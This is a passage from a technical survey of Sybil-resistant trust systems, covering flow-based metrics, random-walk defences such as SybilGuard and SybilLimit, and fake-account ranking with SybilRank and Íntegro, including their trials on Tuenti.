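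If every key has signatures from d people, no rule for accepting keys can withstand the theft of d well-chosen keys. The attacker picks a key that nearly everyone accepts, steals the keys of its d signers, blocks their signatures on the genuine key and uses the stolen keys to sign a forgery. The forgery takes the genuine key's place in an otherwise unchanged graph, so any rule that accepted the genuine key will accept the forgery.

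An edge attack takes more work because the people the attacker fools never sign the forgery. She has to invent d signers for it, and each invented signer needs d people to vouch for it, so she has to fool up to d² people. The number is lower when the same people vouch for several signers, so Levien and Aiken write it as αd² and hope that α is at least 0.5 in realistic graphs. With d = 10 and α = 0.5, the attacker has to either steal 10 keys or fool 50 people.

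A flow rule can come close to both limits if it sets capacities well. Levien and Aiken assign capacities to keys rather than signatures. If every key had the same capacity, a user who directly trusted only two signers would have to let half of the required flow through each, and then most pairs of stolen keys could carry enough flow for a forgery. They therefore gave more capacity to keys close to the user. In their example with d = 3, an attacker with two stolen keys can fool a user only if they are the two keys that user trusts directly, and those keys generally won't fool anyone else. If the attacker steals l keys, with l smaller than d, at most l × d users are vulnerable. With d = 10 and 10,000 users, nine stolen keys could fool at most 90 users.

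The PGP graph was too sparse for this to help. About 35% of the keys in its well-connected core had only one signer, so users had to either reject a large part of the graph or accept forgeries that an attacker could make with a single stolen key. To reach d = 10, every key owner would have to find ten people willing to sign. Levien and Aiken thought only a working prototype could show whether the extra protection was worth that effort.

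### Advogato

Levien used a similar method on Advogato, a website for free-software developers, where members certified one another and only those the system accepted could post articles. The calculation starts from a few trusted accounts, called seeds, and gives each account a capacity that falls with its distance from them. For example, a seed might get 100 units, the accounts it certifies 20 each, the next group 4 each and everyone further out 1. Each accepted account keeps one unit and can pass the rest to accounts it certifies. Advogato finds the largest total flow and accepts the accounts that keep a unit. In this example, an account with a capacity of 20 can get at most 19 others accepted, and one with a capacity of 1 can't get anyone accepted.

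In Levien's security proof, the number of fakes accepted is limited by the total spare capacity of the members the attacker has fooled. Each member's spare capacity is their capacity minus one. If she fools two members with a capacity of 4 and ten with a capacity of 1, she should get at most six fakes accepted, even if she has created a million.

*The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* (Ruderman, 2005) identifies a gap in this proof. Capacity depends on distance from the seed, and the attacker can change the distances. She fools one member close to the seed, which is hard, and many distant members, which is easy. She then gets the close member to certify the distant ones, which brings them closer to the seed and raises their capacities. The proof uses these higher capacities, but the attacker only needed enough effort to fool distant members with a capacity of 1. The number of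 fake accounts she gains can therefore grow with the square of her effort.

Matt Brubeck objected in a comment that the attacker might be able to make the members she fools certify only her own accounts. Ruderman answered that she could place one of her accounts between the close member and the distant ones, and that the attack would then take at most four times as much effort. Brubeck agreed. PageRank's limit on amplification doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the scores the pages had before the attacker fooled their owners.

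About 18 months after its launch, Advogato had more than a thousand active accounts and very little spam or trolling. This is some evidence that the method worked, but it's hard to know how strong the evidence is, because a small site for programmers may not have attracted a serious attacker.

### Sybilproof scores and Sybilproof rankings

Advogato's proof bounds how many fake accounts get in. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) instead considered how to make creating fakes pointless. In their model, the attacker can create any number of identities, link them as she likes and divide the trust she receives among them, but she can't increase the total trust that honest accounts give her. A scoring rule is value-sybilproof if none of her identities can score higher than she would with one account, and rank-sybilproof if none can rank higher than she would with one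 account.

Loiseau (2016) sets out the main results in *Network Economics*. No symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all accounts alike and has no seed, can be rank-sybilproof. Suppose Ben ranks above the seller, and she builds a copy of the whole network out of fake accounts, including a fake Ben. The two halves are identical, so a symmetric rule must give the fake Ben the same score as the real one, and one of the seller's identities now ties with him. Symmetric rules still fail when attackers are limited to a single extra account. A seed removes the symmetry because the calculation starts from the real seed, even if the seller copies its edges.

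Maximum flow from a seed is value-sybilproof, for the same reason that the thousand fakes gained nothing. But it isn't rank-sybilproof, because the seller can improve her rank without improving her score. Suppose she scores 5 and Dan scores 8, and 5 of his 8 units flow through her account while the other 3 arrive by another route. If she withdraws her endorsement of Dan, his score falls to 3 and she overtakes him.

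She can also use fakes to push honest accounts down the ranking. When the flow to each account is measured separately, fifty fakes behind her account can all score 5. An honest shop that scores 4 and used to rank just below her would drop fifty places, although no fake scores higher than she does. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, recognise that many modest scores can add up to a large gain. They still call maximum flow rank-sybilproof because no fake can score higher than the attacker, but this overlooks what she can do to Dan's score.

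PathRank, which scores an account by its shortest path from the seed, is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof. A seller's fake accounts can be reached from the seed only through her, so they are further away and can't rank above her. Withdrawing endorsements doesn't improve her rank either, because it can only lower accounts whose shortest path runs through her, and those already rank below her.

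PathRank is Sybilproof, but it isn't hard to fool, because it relies on a single chain. Levien and Aiken found that a rule based on the shortest chain fails after an attack on just one key. An attacker who fools somebody close to the seed gets a high rank with one account. A Sybilproof rule removes the benefit of extra identities, but it doesn't limit how easily the first one can earn trust.

### Counting votes with SumUp

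For an online vote, the total matters more than any one account's score, so all the votes should share the same flow. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, which is built on this principle. SumUp chooses one trusted account as the vote collector and sends each vote to it through the trust network, using one unit of capacity on every edge the vote crosses. If the seller has three attack edges with a capacity of 1 each, her fifty accounts can get about three votes through to the collector.

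Giving every edge a capacity of 1 would also block honest votes, since a collector with twenty friends could receive only twenty votes. SumUp therefore adds capacity around the collector, much as Levien and Aiken did around the user. The collector hands out tickets, which spread outwards from friend to friend, and an edge that carries more tickets gets more capacity. Edges that no tickets reach keep a capacity of 1. SumUp adjusts the number of tickets to roughly match the number of honest votes, so the area with extra capacity stays small.

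Most attack edges should then lie outside this area, which limits the attacker to about one false vote per attack edge. The figure for SybilLimit, a method based on random walks, is between 10 and 30. SumUp's limit is probabilistic, and an attacker who befriends someone close to the collector can do better. When users mark votes as false, SumUp also reduces the capacity of the edges that carried them, so an attacker who keeps cheating ends up with fewer votes than attack edges.

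Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on social networks from YouTube and Flickr, and applied it to voting records from Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. They found strong evidence of attacks on many of the stories that Digg had marked as popular. But a low number of accepted votes alone can't prove an attack, because SumUp would also reject many of the votes for a story that was popular in a community with few links to the collector.

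### Approving trades with Bazaar

Post, Shah and Mislove designed Bazaar for online marketplaces. It builds its graph from past successful transactions rather than from reviewers' opinions of quality. An edge joins a buyer and a seller, and its capacity is the amount of money they have successfully traded. Before a new sale, Bazaar calculates the maximum flow between the buyer and the seller and treats the sale as risky if the flow is smaller than the price.

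Suppose the seller has made £30 of honest sales and now offers a laptop for £500. Her fifty fake buyers can report millions of pounds of trade with her, but at most £30 can flow between her accounts and the honest part of the market, so Bazaar flags the sale.

Bazaar also has to stop her from using the same £30 to support a string of frauds. While a sale is in progress, it sets aside flow equal to the price. If the sale goes well, Bazaar restores that capacity and strengthens the connection between the two parties. If the buyer reports fraud, Bazaar permanently removes the capacity. The value of her honest trade therefore limits the total she can steal, and opening new accounts doesn't raise that limit.

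Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on records from eBay's British site and found that it limited fraud while rarely interfering with honest sales. Fraud can still be profitable, however, because a seller can do £1,000 of honest business, earn a normal profit on it, and then steal up to £1,000. Bazaar also doesn't provide a useful ranking. Many sellers can reach the same maximum score, as Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anduin*, which adapts flow to payments between AI agents.

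### Credit for work done for others

File-sharing networks depend on people doing work for one another without payment. A user with something to share wants to help people who have helped others, so she needs a way to give them credit. Stannat and colleagues model this with a graph in which an edge from Ana to Ben records the work Ben has done for Ana. Ana gives credit by following the edges outward from herself. A user can exploit this by creating fake accounts that claim to have worked for her.

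In 2011, Seuken and Parkes argued that any reasonable rule would let an attacker obtain work without doing any. They assumed that the rule gives some credit to anyone connected to Ana by a chain of work, and that neither unconnected accounts nor the names of accounts affect the result. Suppose the seller has done some work for Ana, and a genuine newcomer then works for the seller. Ana's rule has to give the newcomer credit, and if he has enough, Ana will work for him. But the seller could invent a newcomer and report the same work. Ana can't tell the two cases apart, so she will work for the fake as well.

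Stannat and colleagues pointed out that the seller had to work for Ana before she could carry out this attack, and Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. If the seller works for ten hours and her fake account gets ten hours of work in return, the network can survive. To restore the impossibility result, Stannat and colleagues added the condition that adding a second fake account doesn't reduce the first one's credit. Each new fake account then brings in at least as much as the first did, without any more work from the seller.

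Maximum flow meets this condition when Ana measures each account separately. An attacker who does ten hours of real work can get ten hours of credit for each of fifty fake accounts, 500 hours in total. BarterCast, a flow-based scheme for file sharing, has this weakness. The attacker can also use a chain of fakes, each claiming to have worked for the one before it, which works if credit doesn't fade from one account to the next.

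Stannat and colleagues then reversed these conditions to find safe rules. Fakes that sit side by side must share the credit that one of them would have received alone, and credit along a chain must shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. A safe rule must also meet conditions on how trust passes from one account to the next and how several paths to the same account add up. If a rule meets all these conditions, the attacker's total score is at most a finite multiple of what she earned honestly, regardless of how many fakes she creates. PageRank and other random-walk methods meet the first two conditions.

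This protection also disadvantages honest people. If ten real people have worked for Ben, they share the credit that one would have received alone, so they have less reason to contribute. To reduce the damage from Sybil attacks, NetFlow also limits how much trust can pass through each account, but Stannat and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing people who contribute from those who don't. *MeritRank* describes a related three-way trade-off for decentralised systems between resisting Sybils, needing no trusted party and being general enough for different uses.

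A limit on scores doesn't always limit the work an attacker can obtain. Personalised PageRank scores can't exceed 1, but an attacker who exchanges strong links with a single fake account can still obtain unlimited work for a limited contribution. Stannat and colleagues therefore have to assume that scores and work go together to derive a limit on work from a limit on scores. Even a rule that passes every test may allow an attacker to obtain ten times the work she contributed, since the theorem only requires the multiple to be finite.

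### What a starting point costs

When each user is her own starting point, scores are personal. Ana and Dan may see different scores for the same shop, and neither score applies to a third user. Yu supports this arrangement, arguing that an honest user can safely treat her own part of the graph as the honest one, and that a dishonest user's results don't need protection. A marketplace that wants to show everyone the same score has to choose the seeds for its users, as Advogato did.

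Flow rules make it harder for honest newcomers to gain trust. A single edge limits the trust that can reach a thousand honest people behind it just as it would for a thousand fakes, because the calculation uses only the edge. An honest shop with no past sales has no flow from anyone in Bazaar's graph. Friedman and Resnick's newcomers could earn a good reputation by cooperating for a while, but under a flow rule they also need someone who is already connected to deal with them or vouch for them.

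A bad seed does even more harm. In the Advogato example, a dishonest seed with a capacity of 100 could give places to 99 fake accounts and leave everyone else out. Using several seeds limits the damage from any one, but makes it more likely that at least one is bad. Even an honest user can be tricked into connecting to an attacker. Yu warns that an attacker may open an account in the name of a user's friend, so friends should confirm each other's accounts through another channel before the software treats them as connected.

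### Vouching systems in use

Vouching systems in current use tend to be simpler than Advogato. Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, admits people by invitation and publishes who invited whom, so moderators can trace a group of bad accounts back to the person who let them in. Debian, which produces a version of Linux, still uses signatures on PGP keys to help establish who its developers are. The wider PGP web of trust has declined. In 2019, attackers added tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of well-known PGP developers, which made the keys unusable in some software. In response, GnuPG began ignoring other people's signatures by default on keys it downloads from public key servers.

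Some open-source maintainers have returned to vouching because AI tools make it easy to produce contributions that look plausible but waste a reviewer's time. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal program, released a tool called Vouch. A project using it keeps a list of people its maintainers have vouched for or denounced, and can automatically close contributions from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. Whitewashing gains little here, since a new account still needs someone to vouch for it.

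Projects can also use one another's lists, so that contributors don't have to prove themselves again. But as with simple chains of PGP signatures, if one project accepts everyone on another's list, a careless maintainer at the second project can let an attacker into both. A plain list also doesn't limit how many accounts that maintainer can approve, so the same mistake could admit a thousand fake accounts.

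## Random walks that limit how many fake identities get in

SybilGuard (2006) and its successor SybilLimit (2008) limit how many fake identities each attack edge can let in, which a plain list of vouched-for people does not. Nobody has to see the whole trust graph to apply the limit. Both systems use random walks, as EigenTrust does, but they use them to decide whether to accept an account rather than to score it.

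### Why a short walk rarely reaches the fakes

If everyone in a network has ten friends, a random walk that starts from Ana could be at any of 10 people after one step, any of up to 100 after two, and any of up to a million after six. The walk spreads more slowly in practice because friends of friends overlap. After enough steps, its position barely depends on where it started. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. In a fast-mixing network, the mixing time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the population adds a small, fixed number of steps.

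A short random walk that starts among honest people will probably stay among them if there are few attack edges. Suppose there are n honest people with ten friends each, and the walk starts from one of them at random. At every step, the chance that the walk is at any particular honest person is at most 1/n. To cross a given attack edge, it must be at the edge's honest end and then choose that edge out of ten, which has a chance of at most 1/(10n) at each step. With g attack edges and w steps, the chance of crossing at least one is at most gw/(10n). Yu and colleagues proved a looser limit of gw/n that holds however many friends each person has. For a million honest people, 10,000 attack edges and ten steps, their limit is 10%, and the ten-friends calculation gives 1%.

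These figures are averages, and people close to an attack edge face a higher risk. But if the average chance is 1%, at most a tenth of honest people can have a chance above 10%. The methods in this section protect most honest people but don't guarantee protection for the rest. Yu gives the example of someone with ten friends, only one of whom is honest, who is therefore more closely connected to the fake region than to the honest one.

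Ana could use this as a crude defence by sending out about a million short walks and accepting whoever she finds at the end of each. Few of the walks would reach fake accounts, so few of the accounts she accepted would be fake. But she would need all million walks to check a single account, and the walks would end most often at the people with the most friends. SybilGuard avoids the first problem by comparing Ana's walk with one from the account she wants to check.

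### SybilGuard's fixed routes

In SybilGuard, each participant draws up a random routing table and keeps it until their friendships change. Suppose Ben's friends are Ana, Cara and Dan. His table might send anything that arrives from Ana on to Cara, anything from Cara on to Dan, and anything from Dan on to Ana. Each friend appears exactly once as a destination.

A walk that follows these tables is called a random route. Two routes that reach a person along the same edge merge. If both reach Ben from Ana, he sends both to Cara, her table sends both the same way, and they stay together from then on. Routes can also be traced backwards, because anything Ben sends to Cara must have come from Ana.

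Acceptance then works as follows:

1. Each person starts a route of w steps along each of her friendships and sends her public key along it.
2. Everyone on the route records the key, along with the edge it arrived on and the number of steps it has taken. There is room for only one key per edge and step number.
3. When Dan wants Ana to accept him, he sends her the list of people on his routes. For each of her own routes, Ana looks for someone who is also on one of his.
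4. She asks that person whether Dan's key is on record. If at least half of her routes find a match in this way, she accepts him.

Two honest people's routes have to be long enough to meet. If each route were a random sample of 2,000 people out of a million, two routes would share about four people on average. The same effect, known as the birthday paradox, makes it likely that two people in a fairly small group share a birthday. Real routes aren't perfectly random samples, but in a simulated network of a million people, a length of 1,906 was enough for 95% of pairs to meet. The length needed grows roughly with the square root of the population.

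Because routes merge, only a limited number of fakes can get in. Suppose the dishonest seller has fooled Cara and has no other attack edge. Every route from the seller's fake accounts into the honest region must cross that edge to Cara, and from there they all follow the same path. The routes can differ only in how many steps they took before reaching her. Cara has w places for keys that arrive along the edge, one for each step number, so the seller can register at most w fakes. If w is about 2,000, each attack edge admits at most about 2,000 fakes, however many the seller creates.

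This depends on most of Ana's own routes staying in the honest region, because she uses a majority rule. Once a route enters the fake region, the seller controls the rest of it and can claim that it meets the routes of all her fakes. When Yu and colleagues simulated 2,500 attack edges, the majority rule protected 99.8% of honest people, and honest people accepted each other 99.8% of the time.

### SybilLimit's many short routes

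A route of 2,000 steps has many chances to stray into the attacker's part of the network, and it gives the attacker 2,000 places to fill with fake identities. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaced it with thousands of short routes. In a test on a million-person network, each person ran 10,000 routes of only ten steps, one in each of 10,000 rounds. Each participant uses a new routing table in every round, but all routes within a round use the same tables, which preserves the merging property.

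Dan registers his key only at the last edge of each of his routes. Ana accepts him only if one of those edges is also the last edge of one of her routes and his key is registered there. Using edges instead of people removes the bias towards popular people, because a long enough walk is equally likely to end on any edge, however unevenly friendships are spread. Each person therefore needs a predictable number of routes, roughly the square root of the number of edges.

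The routes now have ten steps, so each attack edge gives the seller ten places per round instead of 2,000. Over 10,000 rounds that adds up to 100,000 places, more than before, but most don't help her because they aren't on one of Ana's last edges. The number of useful places per attack edge grows only with the length of the routes, which is about the logarithm of the population. In the experiments, each attack edge admitted about ten fakes.

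A few of Ana's 10,000 short routes will almost certainly still stray, and the seller could use a single stray route to match any number of fakes. SybilLimit therefore adds a balance condition. Ana keeps a count for each of her last edges, and when she accepts someone, she adds one to the lowest count among the last edges they share. She turns a newcomer away if this would push that count too far above the average for all her last edges. In the experiments, the limit was four times the average, with a minimum so that the rule didn't block the first few people.

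If Ana accepts a million people through 10,000 last edges, the average count per edge is 100 and the limit is 400. Fifty stray routes could admit at most about 20,000 fakes. The seller can raise the limit only slightly by adding fakes, because it depends on the average across all 10,000 edges. If she adds 100 fakes to each of the fifty stray routes, the average rises by 0.5 and the limit by 2. The limit mostly doesn't affect honest people because their matches are spread fairly evenly over Ana's last edges.

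Ana also has to decide how many routes to run without knowing the size of the honest region. She starts with one and keeps doubling until she would accept about 95% of a benchmark group. She finds the members of this group at the ends of short random walks, so they are mostly honest. The seller could make her stop early by faking matches for honest people. But the seller can't tell who is in the benchmark group, so she would have to do this for nearly all honest people, and running fewer routes doesn't let in more fakes. The published experiments set the number of routes directly, so they didn't test this procedure.

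### When a limit is not low enough

For a million honest people, Yu and colleagues put SybilGuard's limit at about 2,000 fakes per attack edge, up to roughly 15,000 attack edges. Beyond that, a route is more likely than not to stray, and SybilGuard no longer limits the number of fakes at all. SybilLimit admits about 10 per attack edge, up to roughly 100,000 edges. Multiplying these figures by the number of attack edges gives the totals:

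| Attack edges | Fakes admitted by SybilGuard | Fakes admitted by SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 1 million | about 5,000 |
| 10,000 | about 20 million | about 100,000 |
| 50,000 | no limit | about 500,000 |
| 100,000 | no limit | about 1 million |

SybilGuard limits the number of fakes per attack edge but doesn't stop the attacker from winning more edges, so the total can exceed the honest population. In a network of a million honest people, it allows as many fakes as honest people at only about 500 attack edges. In the simulation with 2,500 edges, 99.8% of honest people were protected, but up to 4.8 million fakes could get in. With 10,000 edges, SybilGuard's guarantee still holds, but it allows twenty fakes for every honest person. Under SybilLimit, the same number of edges would let fakes make up about 9% of accepted accounts.

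SybilGuard keeps the limit on fake identities low enough for a voting protocol that tolerates one faulty participant in three until there are about 250 attack edges, and SybilLimit does so until there are about 50,000.

SybilGuard offers some protection even when fakes are in the majority. Ana can group the accounts she accepts by where their routes join hers and along which edge. Fakes that came through the same attack edge will then fall into the same group. With at most five attack edges, at most five groups contain fakes, so if she stores a backup with one member from each of six groups, at least one honest account will hold a copy. With 10,000 attack edges, she would need 10,001 copies for the same guarantee.

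Small networks are easier to overwhelm. On a network of about 106,000 researchers linked by joint papers, SybilLimit admitted about 20 fakes per attack edge, and it took about 5,000 attack edges for the fakes to equal the honest members in number. On networks of 100 people, it still admitted 10 to 20 fakes per edge, so five to ten edges would let in as many fakes as there are honest members.

### The fakes that no such method can exclude

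A better design could not reduce the number of accepted fakes to zero, because an attacker can always hide a few behind each attack edge. Yu and colleagues proved this by attaching a connected cluster of fakes, of some fixed size, to each edge and showing that the enlarged network is still fast mixing. A method that relies only on mixing can't distinguish such a cluster from a small group of honest users with one outside friend, so it must either accept the fakes or reject the honest users too.

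The minimum is therefore a constant number of fakes per attack edge, while SybilLimit's bound grows with the logarithm of the honest population. Stricter rules, such as making every account commit to its routing table in advance, could at best lower that bound to the constant. A method that lets in fewer fakes than that has to use something other than mixing.

### Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper, a decentralised successor to SumUp, assumes more about the shape of the network. As Yu describes it, Ana uses random walks to choose several starting accounts, which are probably honest. Each starting account receives roughly as many tickets as there are honest people. Every account that receives tickets keeps one and divides any others equally among its friends one step further from the start. Ana accepts anyone who receives a ticket from enough of the starting accounts. The fakes can share tickets among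 themselves however they like, but few tickets reach them.

Gatekeeper's limit on fake identities per attack edge grows with the logarithm of the number of attack edges rather than of the population. The limit stays roughly constant as the network grows if there are few attack edges, which improves on SybilLimit, but it is no better than SybilLimit's if there are very many.

In return, the honest region must be balanced as well as fast mixing. In a balanced network, if a search spreads outwards from each honest person in turn, friends first and then their friends, until it covers half of the honest population, almost every honest person turns up in a sizeable share of the searches. Someone on the edge of the network might turn up in very few. Yu, who helped design SybilLimit, knew of no theoretical evidence that social networks are balanced in this way.

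Gatekeeper did better in experiments. On a synthetic network and on graphs from YouTube and Digg, each with about 500,000 accounts, it admitted significantly fewer fakes than SybilLimit while rejecting the same share of honest accounts. But these tests used only 60 attack edges. At 10 to 20 fakes per edge, SybilLimit would have admitted around a thousand fakes among half a million accounts, which most applications could tolerate anyway.

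### SybilInfer

*SybilInfer* (Danezis and Mittal, 2009) estimates the probability that each account is honest, whereas SybilGuard and SybilLimit either accept or reject each account. It assumes that the honest region is fast mixing, that at least one honest account is known, and that whoever runs the method can see the entire graph.

SybilInfer starts many short walks from every account and records only where each one starts and ends. It makes moves to accounts with many friends less likely, so that in a network without an attack the walks should end equally often at every account. It then tests a possible set of honest accounts, which must include the one known to be honest. If the set contains 500 of 1,000 accounts, about half of the walks that start inside it should end inside it. If 70% do, there is probably a bottleneck between the set and the other accounts.

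For any set of accounts, SybilInfer can calculate how likely the recorded walks would be if exactly those accounts were honest. Bayes' theorem converts this into the probability that the set is honest given the walks. There are too many sets to check them all, so SybilInfer samples them by repeatedly adding or removing one account. It keeps changes that make the set more probable and occasionally keeps one that doesn't. Over time, it visits sets in proportion to their probability. If an account appears in 18 of 20 sampled sets, its estimated probability of being honest is 90%.

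An application can use these probabilities directly. For example, an anonymity network can choose a chain of relays in which at least one is very likely to be honest.

Danezis and Mittal argue that in an ideal fast-mixing network, adding any fakes makes the bottleneck more visible, so the attacker gains nothing. Real networks also have natural bottlenecks, such as around groups of new users, so SybilInfer ignores gaps below a threshold. In tests on synthetic networks of 1,000 accounts, 100 of them controlled by an attacker, the attacker could add about 100 fakes unnoticed. Beyond that, SybilInfer flagged the whole group, including the attacker's original 100 accounts. At worst, it wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of honest accounts. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer honest accounts but let in more fakes.

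SybilInfer flagged about 2,000 accounts in a sample of about 33,000 from LiveJournal, a blogging site, before the researchers had added any fakes. The researchers could not determine whether it had caught a real attack or wrongly flagged 6% of the users.

SybilInfer also did far better than SybilLimit when the two were compared on a 1,000-account network. When the attacker controlled 2% of the original accounts, fakes and compromised accounts together made up less than 8% of those SybilInfer accepted, compared with about half for SybilLimit. But a network this small puts SybilLimit at a disadvantage, because twenty compromised accounts with five friends each provide 100 attack edges, enough for 1,000 fakes at ten per edge. Little can be concluded from the comparison about a network of a million accounts, which was also too large for SybilInfer at the time, since its faster version had handled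 up to 30,000.

Yu objects that SybilInfer has no proven limit on how many fakes it accepts or how many honest people it rejects. The proof shows that fakes slow the mixing, but not how much they slow it or how reliably SybilInfer will detect the slowdown. The lack of a proven limit matters because an attacker can search for the arrangement of fakes that works best, while the tests on synthetic networks linked the fakes to one another in only one pattern, similar to that of the honest accounts.

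### What these methods depend on

All four methods depend on attack edges being hard to get. In SybilGuard, two friends set up a secret key outside the system, for instance by phone, and use it to authenticate every message between them. Yu and colleagues also wanted users to have no more than about thirty friends, so that an attacker who hijacked one account would gain at most thirty attack edges. Even with this cap, about 330 hijacked accounts could give an attacker 10,000 attack edges. Hijacking computers whose owners don't use the system gains the attacker nothing.

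Friendships on a social platform are usually much weaker than this, since people accept requests from strangers. Yu considered them too weak for the purpose and suggested using only links that show signs of real trust, such as regular video calls. He noted that testing this idea convincingly would require a large user study.

The honest region also has to be fast mixing, and measurements of real networks differ on how often it is. When mixing is slow, SybilLimit's designers can lengthen the routes until honest people's routes meet, which raises the number of fakes admitted per attack edge in proportion to their length. Or they can keep the routes short and reject more honest people, especially in communities with few links to the rest of the network. Viswanath, Post and colleagues concluded that Sybil defences of this kind all work by detecting the local community around a trusted node, so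 an honest person in a distant community can look like an outsider.

Finally, the verifier has to be honest, which is easy to arrange when all users run the check from their own accounts. An attacker can still concentrate her attack edges around one user and ruin that user's results, but she can't do that to everyone without getting many more edges. A platform that used one user's results for everyone would lose this protection, because the attacker would only have to target that user.

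## Ranking every account on a platform from a few known ones

A social platform usually wants one set of results for everybody, so it can't start from each user's own account as SybilLimit does. But it can see the whole trust graph, check by hand that its trust seeds are genuine, and employ people to inspect suspicious accounts. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes manual inspection at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. Tuenti's users submitted about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts a day, plus 4,000 about photos. Fourteen full-time employees reviewed the reports, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

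Automatic suspension makes too many mistakes, and real users react badly to being wrongly suspended. It also misses many fake accounts. In an experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, Facebook's automated defences caught only 20% of the fake accounts that researchers had planted, and other users had flagged almost all of the ones they caught. Cao and colleagues therefore set out to rank all accounts, with the most suspicious at the bottom, so that human reviewers would know where to start.

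### How SybilRank spreads trust

The SybilRank method divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal shares and receives shares from them. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts. Four rounds are enough for nine accounts, and at the same rate 11 million accounts would need about 24. After the last round, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result.

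Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan are all friends with one another, and so are four fake accounts that belong to the dishonest seller. Cara has also befriended one of the fakes. Ana is the only seed and starts with 2,600 units of trust. In the first round she gives about 867 units to each of her three friends. In the second, Cara splits her 867 four ways, so about 217 units cross the attack edge. SybilRank would stop after the third round:

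| Account | Friends | Trust per friend after 3 rounds | Trust per friend after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (seed) | 3 | 160 | 100 |
| Ben and Dan | 3 | 193 | 100 |
| Cara | 4 | 164 | 100 |
| The fake Cara befriended | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| The other three fakes | 3 | 18 | 100 |

After three rounds, the lowest honest account has more than four times the score of the highest fake. By round fifty, enough trust has leaked across the attack edge to erase this difference, and an account's trust depends only on how many friends it has. Stopping early works because trust evens out within the honest region long before it evens out across the whole graph.

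EigenTrust can't use this trick because its walk keeps jumping back to the seeds, which makes its scores settle quickly and favours accounts near a seed. In a simulation with 10,000 honest accounts, it gave more than 9,400 of them scores too low to distinguish them from fakes. SybilRank gave all honest accounts nearly the same score, with a visible gap between them and the fakes.

If the honest region is fast mixing and the attack edges attach to honest accounts at random, the number of fakes that SybilRank ranks above honest accounts grows at most in proportion to the number of attack edges times the logarithm of the population. SybilLimit's bound grows at the same rate, but SybilRank takes much less computation to run on a whole platform. A prototype on eleven rented machines ranked 160 million simulated accounts in under 33 hours.

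Honest communities with few links to the rest of the network may still receive little trust before the process stops. To address this, Cao and colleagues first ran a standard algorithm that finds communities, then chose seeds in each large community. At Tuenti, this required reviewers to check only about 100 accounts.

### The trial at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on a snapshot of Tuenti from August 2011, with 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They first removed friendships from accounts with extremely many friends. Some of these accounts were well-maintained fakes. They also set aside the newest accounts, because even genuine newcomers have few friends.

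The reviewers inspected 2,000 accounts at the very bottom of the list, and all were fake. They then sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000, working upwards. Every sampled account in the lowest block was fake, as were about 90% of those in the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then to about 10%.

A reviewer checking 350 accounts an hour would need about 570 hours to get through those 200,000 accounts and would find some 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours, even if users reported every one of those fakes. A simpler rule, such as flagging everyone with few friends, would have missed some of them. Most of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts had ten friends or fewer, but hundreds had more than 100.

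The trial shows how many of the suspected accounts were fake, but not how many fakes went undetected. Cao and colleagues estimated that number but had agreed to keep it confidential. Tuenti was also a favourable setting because people could join only by invitation and fakes were often linked to one another, which is not true of every network.

### Íntegro and the people who accept fakes

SybilRank gives a high rank to any fake that befriends enough real people, and such friendships can be cheap. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) cites an underground market where an attacker could connect her accounts to 1,000 users for $26 or less. Its method tries to predict which real users will accept a fake's friend request, and lets less trust pass through these "victims".

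Boshmaf and colleagues trained the predictor on profiles of real people who had received requests from known fakes. The Facebook data covered 8,888 people, about a third of whom had accepted, and the Tuenti data covered 60,000, half of whom had accepted. The predictor uses simple facts such as how many friends someone has, how long they have been a member and when they last updated their profile. Given one victim and one non-victim, it correctly identified the victim 70% of the time on Facebook and 76% on Tuenti, compared with 50% for random guessing.

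Íntegro then gives every friendship a weight between 0 and 1. If p is the higher of the two friends' chances of being a victim, the weight is

w = min(1, 2(1 − p))

A friendship keeps its full weight if neither person's chance is above 50%. If Cara's chance is 95%, all her friendships drop to 0.1, including those with honest people, because the platform doesn't know which of her friends are fake. Trust spreads as in SybilRank, but in proportion to these weights.

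This lowers the victims' rank. In a nine-account example with three attack edges, the victim scores 46, while the other honest accounts score between 105 and 117 and the fakes between 3 and 5. An operator who suspended accounts automatically might therefore reach the victims soon after the fakes, which is another reason to have people check the list.

Predicting victims has an advantage over predicting fakes because the seller can disguise her own accounts but can't control Cara's. She can still look for people who accept strangers without fitting the usual victim profile, and Boshmaf and colleagues recommend retraining the predictor regularly. Their theoretical bound has the same form as SybilRank's but uses the total weight of the attack edges instead of their number, so a hundred attack edges with a weight of 0.1 count as ten. If the predictor is useless and gives everyone a 50% chance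 of being a victim, all weights stay at 1 and Íntegro gives the same ranking as SybilRank.

Boshmaf and colleagues compared Íntegro and SybilRank on Tuenti's daily active users in February 2014, again with samples of 100 accounts. Of the 20,000 accounts each method ranked lowest, 95% were fake for Íntegro and 43% for SybilRank. Checking 20,000 accounts would take about 67 hours and uncover about 19,000 fakes using Íntegro's ranking, or 8,600 using SybilRank's.

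The share of fakes in SybilRank's lowest block fell from 100% in 2011 to 43% in 2014, and differences between the two trials may explain the drop. The 2011 trial cut edges from accounts with more than 800 friends and included many dormant accounts, while the 2014 comparison covered only active ones. Many of the fakes that SybilRank ranked too high in 2014 had more than 300 friends, compared with a site average of 254. Tuenti had also adopted SybilRank between the trials, which may have removed the fakes that were easiest to detect.

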